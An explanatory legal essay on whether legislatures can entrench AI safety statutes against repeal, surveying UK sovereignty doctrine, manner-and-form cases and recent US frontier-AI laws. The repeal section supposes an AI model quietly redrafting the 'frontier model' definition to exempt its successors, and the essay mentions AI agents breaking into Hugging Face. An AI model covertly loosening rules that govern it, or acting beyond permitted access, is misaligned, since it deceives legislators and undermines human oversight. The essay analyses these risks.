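# Whether legislatures can bind their successors through entrenched AI safety statutes

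## What would it mean to entrench an AI safety statute?

Entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal or amend than an ordinary law, or impossible to repeal. Constitutions are commonly entrenched. Amending the US Constitution, for instance, usually requires the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Statutes, the ordinary laws that a legislature passes by simple majority, are normally not entrenched, and the orthodox rule in both the United Kingdom and the United States is that a legislature cannot entrench them. A later legislature may repeal a statute by simple majority, whatever its predecessors wrote into the text. Lawyers usually state this rule as "no legislature can bind its successors." Critics of the rule include the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who hold that legislatures should be free to entrench what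 they enact.

AI safety statutes place safety duties on those who develop or deploy AI systems. They are a recent kind of law, and their sponsors have reason to worry about how long they will last. They apply to some of the world's richest companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models). Colorado repealed a 2024 AI law before it took effect. A legislature that expects such pressure to grow, or expects AI systems themselves to add to it, may want to stop a later majority from amending or repealing its statute.

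### How a statute ends

The most direct way to end a statute is express repeal, in which a later statute names the earlier one and repeals it. The repealing bill passes the same way as the original, by a majority in each house and then the signature of a governor or president, or royal assent in the United Kingdom. The size of the original majority makes no difference. The law firm Akerman reported that Illinois's AI safety bill passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. The House has 118 seats and the Senate 59, so 60 representatives and 30 senators could repeal the law if the governor agreed.

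A legislature can also repeal a law without mentioning it. Suppose a 2027 statute requires developers to have an outside body test each frontier model before release, and a 2031 statute lets them release any model they have tested themselves. Because the two statutes conflict, a court would follow the rule of implied repeal, applying the later one and treating the earlier one as repealed to the extent of the conflict. Courts do this only when they can't find a reading that lets both laws stand, and American courts are especially reluctant to find an implied repeal.

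Amendment can have the same effect less visibly. California's law applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Raising that threshold to 10^30 would leave every duty in the statute but exempt today's models from all of them. A legislature that wants to protect a safety rule therefore has to protect its definitions as well.

### What an entrenching clause adds

An entrenching clause is the part of a statute that restricts how a later legislature may repeal or amend it. These clauses vary in strictness. An absolute bar forbids repeal altogether, as the "eternity clause" of Germany's constitution does for the country's basic democratic principles. A supermajority clause requires more than a simple majority, typically two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes. A referendum clause leaves the decision to the voters. Under the mildest form, a later statute repeals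 the protected rule only if it expressly says so. This prevents implied and accidental repeal and makes legislators vote openly on whether to repeal the rule, but a simple majority can still do so.

A short model clause makes the mechanics easier to follow, and it can serve as a test case under British and American law alike:

(P) No developer may release a frontier model without an outside safety test.

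(R) Only a vote of two-thirds of each house may repeal P or R.

P is the safety rule and R is the entrenching clause. "Repeal" in R has to cover amendment and implied repeal too, for the reasons just given. In Congress, 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators could pass both P and R, leaving aside vacancies and the Senate's own procedural rules. Repeal would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators could block it even if everyone else in Congress and the president wanted it. That asymmetry makes entrenchment attractive to those who pass it, and is also the basis for the democratic complaint against it.

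The last two words of R extend its protection to R itself. Without them, a later majority that wanted to repeal P but fell short of two-thirds could repeal R first, because R would be an ordinary provision. P would then be an ordinary provision too, and the same majority could repeal it, perhaps in the next section of the same bill. New Zealand's Electoral Act has this gap. Section 268 allows changes to certain electoral rules, including the voting age and the secret ballot, only by three-quarters of all members of Parliament or by referendum. But section 268 does not protect itself, so a bare majority could legally repeal it and then change the rules it protects.

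Adding another clause to protect R does not help, because that clause would need its own protection, and so on without end. The drafter avoids this regress by making R refer to itself. A clause that does this is self-entrenched, meaning that by its own terms a simple majority cannot remove it as a preliminary step.

Self-reference only fixes a drafting fault in R. R is still a provision that one legislature passed by simple majority, and it purports to restrict a later legislature that will also act by simple majority. If the orthodox maxim is right, the later legislature may repeal R despite its wording. Whether a court would give R any effect depends on the constitution under which the legislature sits, and careful drafting cannot settle it.

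### The AI safety statutes of December 2026

Four laws come closest to the kind of statute a legislature might want to entrench, though only two of them impose duties on developers so far.

California was the first American state to enact such a statute. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Developers must also publish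 a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The threshold for reporting an incident is high. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, California officials said the episode fell below it, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

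New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to the Californian text, according to Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish a safety framework every year, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. These duties seem not to start until January 2027, since *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* gives that date for the law's requirements on large model makers.

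Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. From 2028, the largest developers must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The audit is the main novelty, and the three states otherwise share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* lists the common elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

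The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a much broader law that also covers uses of AI in areas such as hiring and policing. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can add models trained with less compute case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

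The United Kingdom appears to have no counterpart. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, studies frontier AI models, but no Act of Parliament seems to require a safety test before one is released. For Britain, the model clause therefore represents a law that Parliament might pass one day.

P is also stricter than anything in the three American statutes. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model, but a developer that used none could apparently say so and release the model anyway. The Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance once a year and does not approve individual models for release. The auditing profession that P presupposes is only now taking shape. California passed laws in 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and create a state register of them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states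 laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

None of the four laws appears to contain an entrenching clause. The official digest of SB 53, which summarises the whole bill, mentions no limit on repeal or amendment. The Californian and Illinois statutes override local rules on the subject, but this restrains cities and counties, not future state legislatures. New York has already amended the RAISE Act through another bill, S.8828, which suggests that ordinary legislation can change it. The EU's act is a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council can amend by the same procedure they used to make it.

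Their drafters seem to have expected revision. The California Legislature wrote into SB 53 a finding that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must send the legislature a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a means of gathering evidence for later policy and warns that acting too early risks locking in rules that do not work. A legislature that added R to such a statute would depart from the thinking behind the existing ones.

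### Who or what might drive a repeal

"AI-driven repeal" can mean three different things, and the case for entrenchment changes with the meaning.

The most familiar is lobbying by AI companies. This is ordinary interest-group politics, and the companies do not all take the same side. Akerman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while three technology trade groups criticised or opposed it. One of them, Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, wrote to lawmakers on the morning of the House vote urging them to reject the bill, but no member voted against it.

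In another sense, the drivers are people who use AI as a tool. A campaign group might have a model draft a repeal bill, find the undecided legislators and write a different letter to each of them. The aim is still human, and the group need not have any link to the AI industry. The tool changes how quickly the group can press its case and how much that costs. A company that lobbies with its own models fits both descriptions.

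In the remaining sense, AI systems themselves act to loosen the rules that govern them. For example, legislative staff might ask a model to tidy up the definitions in an old statute, and the model might, unprompted, define "frontier model" so that its own successors fall outside P. Human legislators would still vote on the new wording, perhaps without noticing what it changed.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of this worry in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a paper on legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow the law and reason with legal methods. They observe that AI systems are starting to take part in making law by generating legislative text, interpreting statutes and even drafting judicial opinions. If those systems shape the law that governs AI, the subjects of the law "in effect, write their own law", without any legitimate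 authority to do so. Kolt and colleagues compare this with regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. They list the problem among the open questions of their field and offer no example of a system that has yet rewritten its own constraints.

Repeal also matters more because the target of legal alignment updates "automatically" when a legislature enacts, amends or repeals a law, which Kolt and colleagues count as an advantage. Under the model clause, a law-following system would refuse to help its developer release an untested model while P stands. Once a legislature repeals P, the developer's legal duty and the system's reason to refuse end together, so the safeguard in the system lasts only as long as the statute.

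Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting AI systems' role in lawmaking and keeping consequential legal decisions in human hands. R would instead leave AI systems free to draft bills and argue for them, but would require more human legislators to agree before P can be repealed.

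## Why can the UK Parliament not bind its successors?

In the United Kingdom, R would fail because of parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that Parliament can make or unmake any law and that no court may set its Acts aside. Unlike most countries, the UK has no written constitution that ranks above ordinary statutes. An Act on AI safety therefore has the same formal rank as the Acts that set up the Scottish Parliament, and a later Act passed in the ordinary way can repeal any of them. Lord Reed, President of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in the paper *Mechanisms of Constitutional Review* (2026) that Parliament could repeal any law, including the Human Rights Act.

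### The orthodox doctrine

The rule is much older than the British Parliament. *Constitutional Fundamentals* (1980), a set of lectures by the English lawyer H. W. R. Wade, traces it to a letter by Cicero about the Roman politician Clodius, who had attached sanctions to one of his laws to make it nearly impossible to repeal. Cicero wrote that if such devices worked, no law could be repealed, and that whoever repeals a law also repeals its provision against repeal.

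William Blackstone cited this letter in his eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. He reasoned that the legislature is the sovereign power and "acknowledges no superior upon earth". If an earlier Parliament's laws could bind the present one, the earlier Parliament would be its superior.

A. V. Dicey gave the doctrine its modern form in 1885. Under it, Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever", and nobody has the right to override or set aside what it enacts. R conflicts with both parts of the doctrine, because a majority short of two-thirds could not repeal P, and a court that enforced R would be setting aside an Act of Parliament.

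Blackstone's argument works by contradiction. If the Parliament of 2027 could bind the Parliament of 2031, there would be a law that the 2031 Parliament could not unmake, so that Parliament would not be sovereign. But every Parliament is sovereign, so the 2027 Parliament cannot bind it. Ekins's *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* includes this one limit on Parliament's power in the doctrine itself, stating that Parliament may enact any law, "save only that it may not bind its successors".

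Early in the twentieth century A. B. Keith, a scholar of imperial law, applied the doctrine to a clause almost identical to R. In *Responsible Government in the Dominions*, he imagined an Act under which only two-thirds majorities in both houses could repeal a certain provision and the section containing it. He wrote that the clause would be "a mere dead letter" because the next Parliament could override it by a simple majority without mentioning it. His view matched the practice of the time. When Canada asked that a 1907 Act on subsidies to its provinces describe the new amounts as "final and unalterable", London left the words out as improper in an Act of Parliament.

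### Two kinds of sovereignty

The weak point in Blackstone's argument is the premise that every Parliament is sovereign, because "sovereign" can mean two things. Suber's *Omnipotence and Immutability* sets out the distinction, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew. A Parliament with continuing omnipotence can do anything except reduce the power of later Parliaments. A Parliament with self-embracing omnipotence can do anything, including limit itself, and if it does so, its successors inherit less power than it had.

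The same puzzle arises about an all-powerful god. Either the god can never give up any of its power, so there is one thing it cannot do, or it can give some up and may one day no longer be all-powerful. Neither is the obviously correct meaning of "omnipotent". Blackstone's argument shows that a Parliament with continuing omnipotence cannot bind its successors, but it gives no reason to think that the UK Parliament has that kind. If the 2027 Parliament had the self-embracing kind, it could pass R, and the 2031 Parliament would not be sovereign over P.

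Suber reports that, for Hart, which kind of power a given Parliament has is an empirical question that depends on what judges and other officials accept as law. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart writes that an outside observer would report that people in England recognise as law "whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts". Hart called such a practice a rule of recognition. British courts have so far treated Parliament's power as continuing, and this practice, rather than the idea of sovereignty alone, explains why Parliament cannot bind its successors.

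### Why a statute cannot change the rule

Wade argued in *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955) that even if the bar on entrenchment is only a rule that judges follow, Parliament cannot change it by statute, although it can change other judge-made rules that way. No statute could have created the rule that courts obey Acts of Parliament, since the statute would have had no authority until courts already followed the rule. Wade concluded that no statute can alter or abolish the rule either. It rests on the judges' loyalty, which is a political fact as well as the foundation of the legal system.

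On this view, R is an instruction to judges to disregard certain future Acts. Judges would choose between R and a future Act by the rule they already accept, under which the latest Act prevails, however strongly R is worded.

The second step of the argument is less secure than the first. A rule can begin as a practice and still allow for its own amendment. Judges might accept a rule that they should obey Parliament, including when it changes how future Acts must be made, and a statute could then lawfully alter the rule. Logic does not exclude this, but Wade's better answer was that British judges accept no such rule. In *Constitutional Fundamentals*, Wade found plenty of judicial authority for the orthodox view and none against it, so the case against R depends heavily on what the courts have done.

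Wade thought the judges' loyalty could shift even without a revolution. If Parliament entrenched a bill of rights by requiring a two-thirds majority to change it, and then respected that rule for 50 or 100 years, a new generation of judges might come to regard the old doctrine as obsolete. But Wade thought this would be too slow and uncertain to be of practical interest, and a legislature worried about AI in the 2030s would probably agree.

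Wade proposed changing the judges' oath of office so that they swore to treat as invalid any Act that broke an entrenched clause. A later Parliament could try to restore the old oath by simple majority. The new oath might tell judges to ignore that Act too, but Wade conceded that a determined government could then look for new judges. He also accepted that strong enough political forces can always overcome a legal restraint.

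In 1978, a House of Lords committee concluded that Parliament could not legally entrench a bill of rights by requiring a two-thirds majority or a referendum to repeal it. According to Wade, three of the country's most senior judges broadly agreed. Lord Hailsham, a former Lord Chancellor, had reservations, but the committee thought these reflected hope more than confidence that entrenchment could work.

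### The slum-clearance cases

The leading judgments on this question concern compensation for slum property. The Acquisition of Land (Assessment of Compensation) Act 1919 set the compensation public authorities had to pay when they compulsorily bought land. Section 7 provided that other statutes authorising such purchases would take effect subject to the Act's terms, and that inconsistent provisions "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The Housing Act 1925 then set less generous compensation for slum property, without expressly repealing section 7.

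In *Vauxhall Estates v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), a company with property in a Liverpool clearance area claimed the higher amount. It argued that the words "shall not have effect" applied to future statutes as well as existing ones, and that the 1925 terms therefore had no effect. The High Court rejected the claim. Mr Justice Avory thought that no Act could prevent a future Act from interfering with it.

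Another landowner made the same argument over a clearance scheme in east London. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), the Court of Appeal again applied the 1925 terms. Lord Justice Maugham held that Parliament cannot bind itself as to the form of later legislation, and cannot legislate to prevent a later statute on the same subject from repealing an earlier one by implication.

These cases are weaker authority against R than textbooks sometimes suggest. Section 7 required no special majority, so the landowners were only asking the courts to exclude implied repeal. Maugham's remark about form is wide enough to cover a two-thirds clause, but the court did not need it to decide the case. No British court seems to have ruled on an Act passed without a two-thirds majority that an earlier Act required. Still, the two cases establish that a statute cannot require later Parliaments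 to repeal it expressly, and it is hard to see how it could then require two-thirds of the votes.

### European law as an exception

When the United Kingdom joined the European Communities, Parliament enacted a provision much like section 7 but far broader. Section 2(4) of the European Communities Act 1972 made every enactment "passed or to be passed" subject to Community law, later EU law. The ministers who took the bill through Parliament insisted that Parliament's sovereignty was safe because no statute could destroy it. Wade remarked in 1980 that they had left the judges a puzzle, because a new Act was bound to conflict with European law sooner or later.

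The conflict arose over the Merchant Shipping Act 1988, which allowed fishing boats to be registered as British only if their owners met conditions of nationality, residence and domicile. The government wanted to stop companies controlled mainly from Spain from registering boats as British and using up the British catch quota. A group of companies led by Factortame Ltd argued that the conditions broke Community law. In 1990, after a ruling from the European Court of Justice, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ordered the government not to enforce the conditions against the companies while the case continued. The judges gave priority to the 1972 Act, although under the rule in *Ellen Street* the 1988 Act should have prevailed as the later statute.

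Wade thought this was a revolution, because the Parliament of 1972 had bound the Parliament of 1988 and the judges had changed their allegiance. The legal theorist Trevor Allan replied that there had been no break, because the judges had good legal reasons within the existing constitution. Lord Bridge, one of the judges in *Factortame*, gave a narrower explanation at an earlier stage of the litigation. He treated section 2(4) as if it had added a clause to the 1988 Act that preserved Community rights. On that reading, the 1972 Act only changed how courts understood later statutes, and Parliament could still have overridden European law in plain words.

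The House of Lords never chose between these theories. The public law scholar Mark Elliott observes in *Nothing to see here?* (Public Law for Everyone, 2023) that the judges acknowledged the effects of section 2(4) but hardly explored them.

Later events support the narrow explanation. In 2018 Parliament legislated by ordinary majorities to repeal the 1972 Act, and the repeal took effect on 31 January 2020. The Act's clause giving EU law priority over later statutes had worked for decades, but it did not prevent Parliament from repealing it. The clause was also backed by a treaty and a European court, and a purely domestic AI Act would have neither.

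### Constitutional statutes

British judges have since developed a weaker form of protection that does not depend on European law. It began with the case of Steven Thoburn, a Sunderland greengrocer whom magistrates convicted for using scales that weighed only in pounds and ounces. Ministers had banned such scales through regulations made under the 1972 Act. Thoburn argued that the Weights and Measures Act 1985, which allowed trade in both imperial and metric units, had impliedly repealed the ministers' power to make those regulations.

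The High Court dismissed the appeal in *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002). Lord Justice Laws found no real conflict between the two Acts, but he also divided statutes into ordinary and constitutional ones. As Reed quotes the test, a constitutional statute either "conditions the legal relationship between citizen and State in some general, overarching manner" or changes the scope of fundamental constitutional rights. He counted the 1972 Act as constitutional, along with Magna Carta, the Acts of Union and the Human Rights Act. A later Act can repeal an ordinary statute by implication, but repealing a constitutional statute requires express words, or words so specific that Parliament's intention is beyond doubt.

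Laws presented this as a development of the common law, the law that judges make. On his account, Parliament itself still cannot forbid the repeal of its Acts, so it cannot give an Act constitutional status by declaring it constitutional.

The Supreme Court cast some doubt on the doctrine of constitutional statutes in *Allister* (2023). The Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the Brexit settlement, required charges on some goods entering Northern Ireland from Great Britain. James Allister, a unionist politician, and others argued that this violated the Acts of Union 1800, which promised the people of Great Britain and Ireland "the same footing" in trade. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2023), the judges accepted that the two conflicted but unanimously dismissed the case. Section 7A of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 made all enactments subject to the Protocol,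 so the Protocol overrode the trade promise for as long as the Protocol applied. The court described the debate about constitutional statutes as "academic".

Section 7A does not mention the Acts of Union, but its general wording, which covers all enactments, was enough to suspend part of the statute that created the union with Ireland.

Scholars disagree about what remains of *Thoburn*. Majewski (2023) thinks the judgment in *Re Allister* can be read as denying that British law has a separate doctrine of constitutional statutes. Oliver Garner of the Bingham Centre, a legal research institute, sees a possible return to the pre-1972 orthodoxy. Elliott and Nick Kilford are more cautious. They point to earlier judgments, some from the Supreme Court itself, that give constitutional norms extra weight, and doubt that the court could have overturned them while avoiding the theory.

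The cautious reading seems better. Section 7A expressly dealt with the conflict, so the court had no implied repeal to consider. Reed, who sat in *Allister*, quoted the *Thoburn* test again in 2026 without rejecting it, though he was explaining that Parliament can repeal "so-called" constitutional statutes like any others.

### The Acts of Union and the independence statutes

Parliament has used ordinary statutes to change settlements that the Acts of Union declared permanent, even though those Acts look like the best historical evidence that it can bind its successors. The legislation that joined England and Scotland in 1707 declared certain guarantees permanent, including the Presbyterian settlement of the Scottish church and universities, but the Universities (Scotland) Act 1853 freed most professors from a religious test. The Acts of 1800 also made the established church in Ireland permanent,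 and the Irish Church Act 1869 removed its established status.

Dicey took these repeals as proof that the guarantees had never been binding. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that the guarantees might more plausibly count as "highly successful entrenchments", since they lasted longer than many constitutions do. The Scottish test had survived for almost 150 years and the Irish establishment for almost 70.

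However, a law's long survival is weak evidence that Parliament was legally barred from repealing it. A law also lasts when no majority wants to repeal it, or when repeal would offend people the government needs. Showing that "forever" had legal force would require an example of a Parliament that wanted to repeal a guarantee but held back because it believed it lacked the power. The Parliaments of 1853 and 1869 wanted change and legislated for it. Posner and Vermeule's reading is more persuasive as the political claim that a solemn promise may make later legislators hesitate even if no court would enforce it.

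Some Scottish judges have questioned whether Parliament's sovereignty is unlimited. In *MacCormick v Lord Advocate* (1953), two Scots objected to the new queen's title of Elizabeth the Second, since Scotland had never had an Elizabeth the First. They lost, but Lord Cooper, Scotland's senior judge, called unlimited parliamentary sovereignty "a distinctively English principle". The old Scottish Parliament had lacked it, and Cooper saw no reason why the new Parliament of Great Britain should have inherited only the English doctrine. In *Gibson v Lord Advocate* (1975), a dispute about fishing rights, Lord Keith left open what a court should do if Parliament tried to abolish the Church of Scotland or the Court of Session, the country's highest civil court. In *Constitutional Law*, a list of leading cases, Crummey marks the discussion of sovereignty in *Gibson* as obiter, meaning that the decision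 did not depend on it.

Even if Cooper was right, his point would not help R. The Union agreement created the Parliament of Great Britain, so its terms might limit that Parliament as a constitution limits the legislature it creates. An AI safety Act, however, would come from an existing Parliament. Wade saw some force in treating the Union as fundamental law, but thought the argument had come too late for the courts to accept.

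The statutes that gave British colonies their independence are another apparent exception. Section 4 of the Statute of Westminster 1931 provided that no future Act would extend to a Dominion, such as Canada or Australia, unless the Act declared that the Dominion had requested and consented to it. Lord Sankey, then Lord Chancellor, said in 1935 that Parliament could still repeal or disregard this requirement as a matter of abstract law, but that this was "theory and has no relation to realities".

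If Parliament legislated for Ghana today, a British court might well accept the Act as valid, but Ghana's courts would ignore it. Wade regarded Ghana's independence in 1957 as a disguised legal revolution. Its constitution formally derived from British law, but from then on Ghana's own judges would decide what counted as law there. An AI safety Act transfers nobody to another legal system, so the same courts that applied P in 2027 would have to apply its repeal in 2031.

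### The model clause in a British court

Suppose Parliament enacts P and R in 2027 with the support of every party. In 2031 a new government passes an Act that reads "P and R are repealed". The Commons approves it by 330 votes to 300, the Lords agree by a similar margin, and the King gives assent. A developer then releases an untested frontier model, and a campaign group asks a court to enforce P, arguing that the 2031 Act lacked the required two-thirds majority.

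Once the court found that the Commons, the Lords and the monarch had enacted the 2031 Act, it would apply the Act. P would no longer be in force, and the developer would have broken no law. No precedent matches these facts, but the 1978 committee considered this kind of clause and thought it ineffective, and Reed's 2026 account of Parliament's power makes no exception for statutes with a two-thirds clause. The main academic challenge is that R is a rule about procedure that leaves Parliament free to enact any policy it likes. A few judges also questioned unlimited sovereignty in *Jackson*, a 2005 case about how Parliament makes law, but their doubts about what Parliament may do are not authority for letting an earlier Parliament bind a later one.

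A court could protect P a little more if the 2031 Parliament contradicted it without mentioning it. For example, the new Act might be a general law to promote technology that lets companies release "any software product" they have tested themselves. Under the ordinary rule of implied repeal, the new Act would override P. But if P belonged to a constitutional statute, the outside safety test would survive under *Thoburn* until Parliament removed it in clear terms.

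P would probably not qualify, because it regulates what companies may sell, much as medicines law does, and does not define the relationship between citizen and State. An Act that gave people rights against government decisions made by AI would be more likely to qualify, but its sponsors could not be sure of its status in advance, because a judge would decide that only when a conflict reached court.

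The protection would also be easy to remove. After *Allister*, the drafter of the technology bill might need only to add that it applies "notwithstanding any other enactment". Constitutional status also would not stop a clause that expressly narrowed P's definition of "frontier model".

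## Can a parliament bind its successors on procedure, if not on substance?

Model clause R raises the number of votes a later Parliament would need to let companies release untested frontier models, but does not forbid that decision. Some constitutional lawyers think this difference could make the clause enforceable. They accept that Parliament cannot prevent its successors from changing a policy, but argue that it can change the procedure by which its successors make law, and that courts must then hold them to the new procedure. Lawyers call this the manner-and-form theory, after a phrase in a British statute of 1865 about colonial legislatures.

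### The theory and its critics

The English constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings developed the theory in the 1930s. Before judges can apply an Act, they must know that it is one. The test they use is itself a rule of law, which normally requires the Commons, the Lords and the monarch to have all agreed to the Act. Parliament can change any rule of law, so it can change this one, and judges must then use the new test.

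Suppose Parliament enacts R and a later bill to repeal P wins 52 per cent of the votes in each house. On Jennings's view, the bill has the same status as one the Lords rejected. A court could ignore it without setting aside an Act of Parliament, because no Act would exist. Loveland (2022), in *The Right Honourable Boris Johnson MP v The Prime Minister*, an article written around an imaginary Supreme Court judgment, quotes Jennings's conclusion that Parliament's power to change the law "includes the power to change the law affecting itself".

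R. F. V. Heuston restated the theory in 1964, separating rules about a legislature's membership and procedure from rules about what it may enact. He argued that courts could enforce the first kind, even by stopping a bill before royal assent, but could never question the content of an Act. This distinction also answers Blackstone's worry about one Parliament becoming another's superior, because the Parliament of 2031 could still repeal P if it followed the prescribed procedure.

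The orthodox reply is that "Parliament can change this one" does not follow from "Parliament can change any rule of law". As the previous section explained, Wade thought that no statute could change the rule that judges must obey Acts of Parliament. In *Parliamentary Sovereignty's Premature Obituary* (2012), the Australian scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy similarly argues that the rule can change only if officials in general come to accept the change, and "not by Parliament acting unilaterally". On that view, R would have no force until judges accepted it.

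Procedure is also hard to separate from substance. A clause that allowed repeal only by a unanimous House of Commons would be procedural in form but would effectively ban repeal. A two-thirds requirement is milder, but a majority could still follow every step correctly and lose. Goldsworthy accepts some rules about form, such as a requirement that Parliament use explicit language to override an earlier Act, but in *The manner and form theory of parliamentary sovereignty* (2021) he argues that supermajority requirements are inconsistent with parliamentary sovereignty. If judges and other senior officials accepted a binding referendum requirement, Parliament would sometimes share its sovereignty with the voters.

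Michael Gordon, the theory's most thorough recent defender, offers only limited support for R. Heuston valued special procedures as a guard against the abuse of power, but Gordon rejects that justification, according to *The manner and form theory of parliamentary sovereignty* (Lakin, 2018), a review of Gordon's book. Gordon defends the theory on the basis of majority rule, and a two-thirds requirement conflicts with the idea that every vote should count the same. On his account Parliament may change its procedures in any way it chooses, so R could be lawful, but his commitment to majority rule is a reason not to pass it.

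### Courts that enforced a special procedure

Supporters of the theory rely mainly on cases from former British colonies. Where no special procedure was required, a later Act overrode an earlier one there too. In *McCawley v The King* (1920), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Empire, held that Queensland's parliament could depart from its own constitution by an ordinary Act because nothing in that constitution clearly required more.

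New South Wales soon enacted a clause that did. In 1929 its conservative government expected to lose the next election to Labor, which it thought would abolish the Legislative Council, the appointed upper house. The parliament therefore added section 7A to the state's Constitution Act. No bill to abolish the Council could go to the Governor for royal assent until voters had approved it at a referendum. The same rule applied to any bill to repeal section 7A, so the clause entrenched itself, as R does.

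Labor won in 1930 and passed repeal bills through both houses without holding a referendum. Arthur Trethowan, a member of the Council, asked the state's courts to stop the bills from going to the Governor, and they did. The High Court of Australia upheld the decision in 1931, as did the Privy Council in 1932, in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*. A majority about to lose office had bound its successor, as the sponsors of R would like to do. Voters refused to abolish the Council at a referendum in 1961, and it still exists.

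The Privy Council rested its decision on section 5 of the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a British statute that ranked above state law. Section 5 allowed a colonial legislature to make laws about its own constitution, powers and procedure, provided it passed them in the manner and form required by the law then in force, which included section 7A.

*Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) concerned the voting rights of South Africans whom the law classed as "Coloured", mostly people of mixed descent. The South Africa Act 1909, the British statute that created the country's Parliament, let it pass most laws by simple majority in each house, sitting separately. But a law removing voting rights in the Cape because of race needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together, as did any change to this requirement. In 1951 the National Party government used an Act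 passed by the ordinary procedure to move Coloured voters in the Cape to a separate electoral roll.

South Africa's highest court unanimously held the Act invalid. The government had argued that the Parliament of an independent country could not be subject to such a limit. Chief Justice Centlivres replied that South Africa was fully sovereign and its Parliament could pass any law it liked, but that the two houses had to sit separately for some subjects and together for others.

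The Privy Council reached a similar result for Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (1964), which law reports date to 1965. A tribunal had convicted Ranasinghe of bribery. The government had appointed its members under a 1958 Act, although the constitution left the appointment of judicial officers to an independent commission. Parliament could amend the constitution, but only if the Speaker certified that two-thirds of all members of the lower house had voted for the bill. The 1958 bill had no certificate. The prosecution argued that a sovereign parliament had passed the Act and that royal assent had cured any defect. The judges rejected these arguments and held the conviction void.

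*Attorney-General (WA) v Marquet* (2003) was partly about the meaning of the word "amend". Western Australia's government wanted to end an electoral system that gave rural votes extra weight. Any bill to "amend" the relevant Act needed an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all members of each house, not just those voting. The government lacked that majority in the upper house, so it introduced one bill to repeal the Act and another to replace it. The High Court of Australia held that "amend" covered this repeal and replacement and that the bills could not be presented for assent.

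### Enlarging the chamber

The South African government eventually got its two-thirds majority. It first passed an Act that let Parliament sit as a court and overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down as well. The two-thirds rule did not protect the Senate's size or membership, so in 1955 an ordinary Act enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how they were chosen. This gave the National Party 77 seats. In 1956 the two houses sat together, reached two-thirds and removed the Coloured voters' protection. The highest court, which the government had also enlarged, upheld the result.

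A government that can add enough loyal members to a chamber can meet any supermajority requirement. In a chamber of 100 members, a government with 55 seats is 12 short of two-thirds. If it adds 35 loyal members, it has 90 of 135 seats, which is exactly two-thirds.

R is open to the same manoeuvre because it does not fix the size of either house. The British government could enlarge the House of Lords without a statute, since the prime minister can advise the monarch to create new peers. Replacing the fraction with a fixed number of votes would weaken R further, because a larger chamber can reach a fixed number more easily. To prevent this, a drafter would have to entrench the size of each house and the way its members are chosen, which would make the clause resemble a constitution.

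### What the cases prove for Westminster

Wade thought *Trethowan* could be "disposed of in a moment", because the parliament of New South Wales got its powers from a statute, and courts can stop any statutory body from exceeding its powers. The same objection applies to the other cases. South Africa's Parliament owed its existence to the 1909 Act and Ceylon's to a written constitution. The court in *Marquet* relied on section 6 of the Australia Act 1986, which had replaced the 1865 rule for the Australian states. It saw no room, at least where section 6 applied, for a wider principle that parliaments can bind themselves on procedure. In *Ranasinghe*, the Privy Council itself noted that the United Kingdom, by contrast, has no governing instrument that prescribes how its Parliament must make law.

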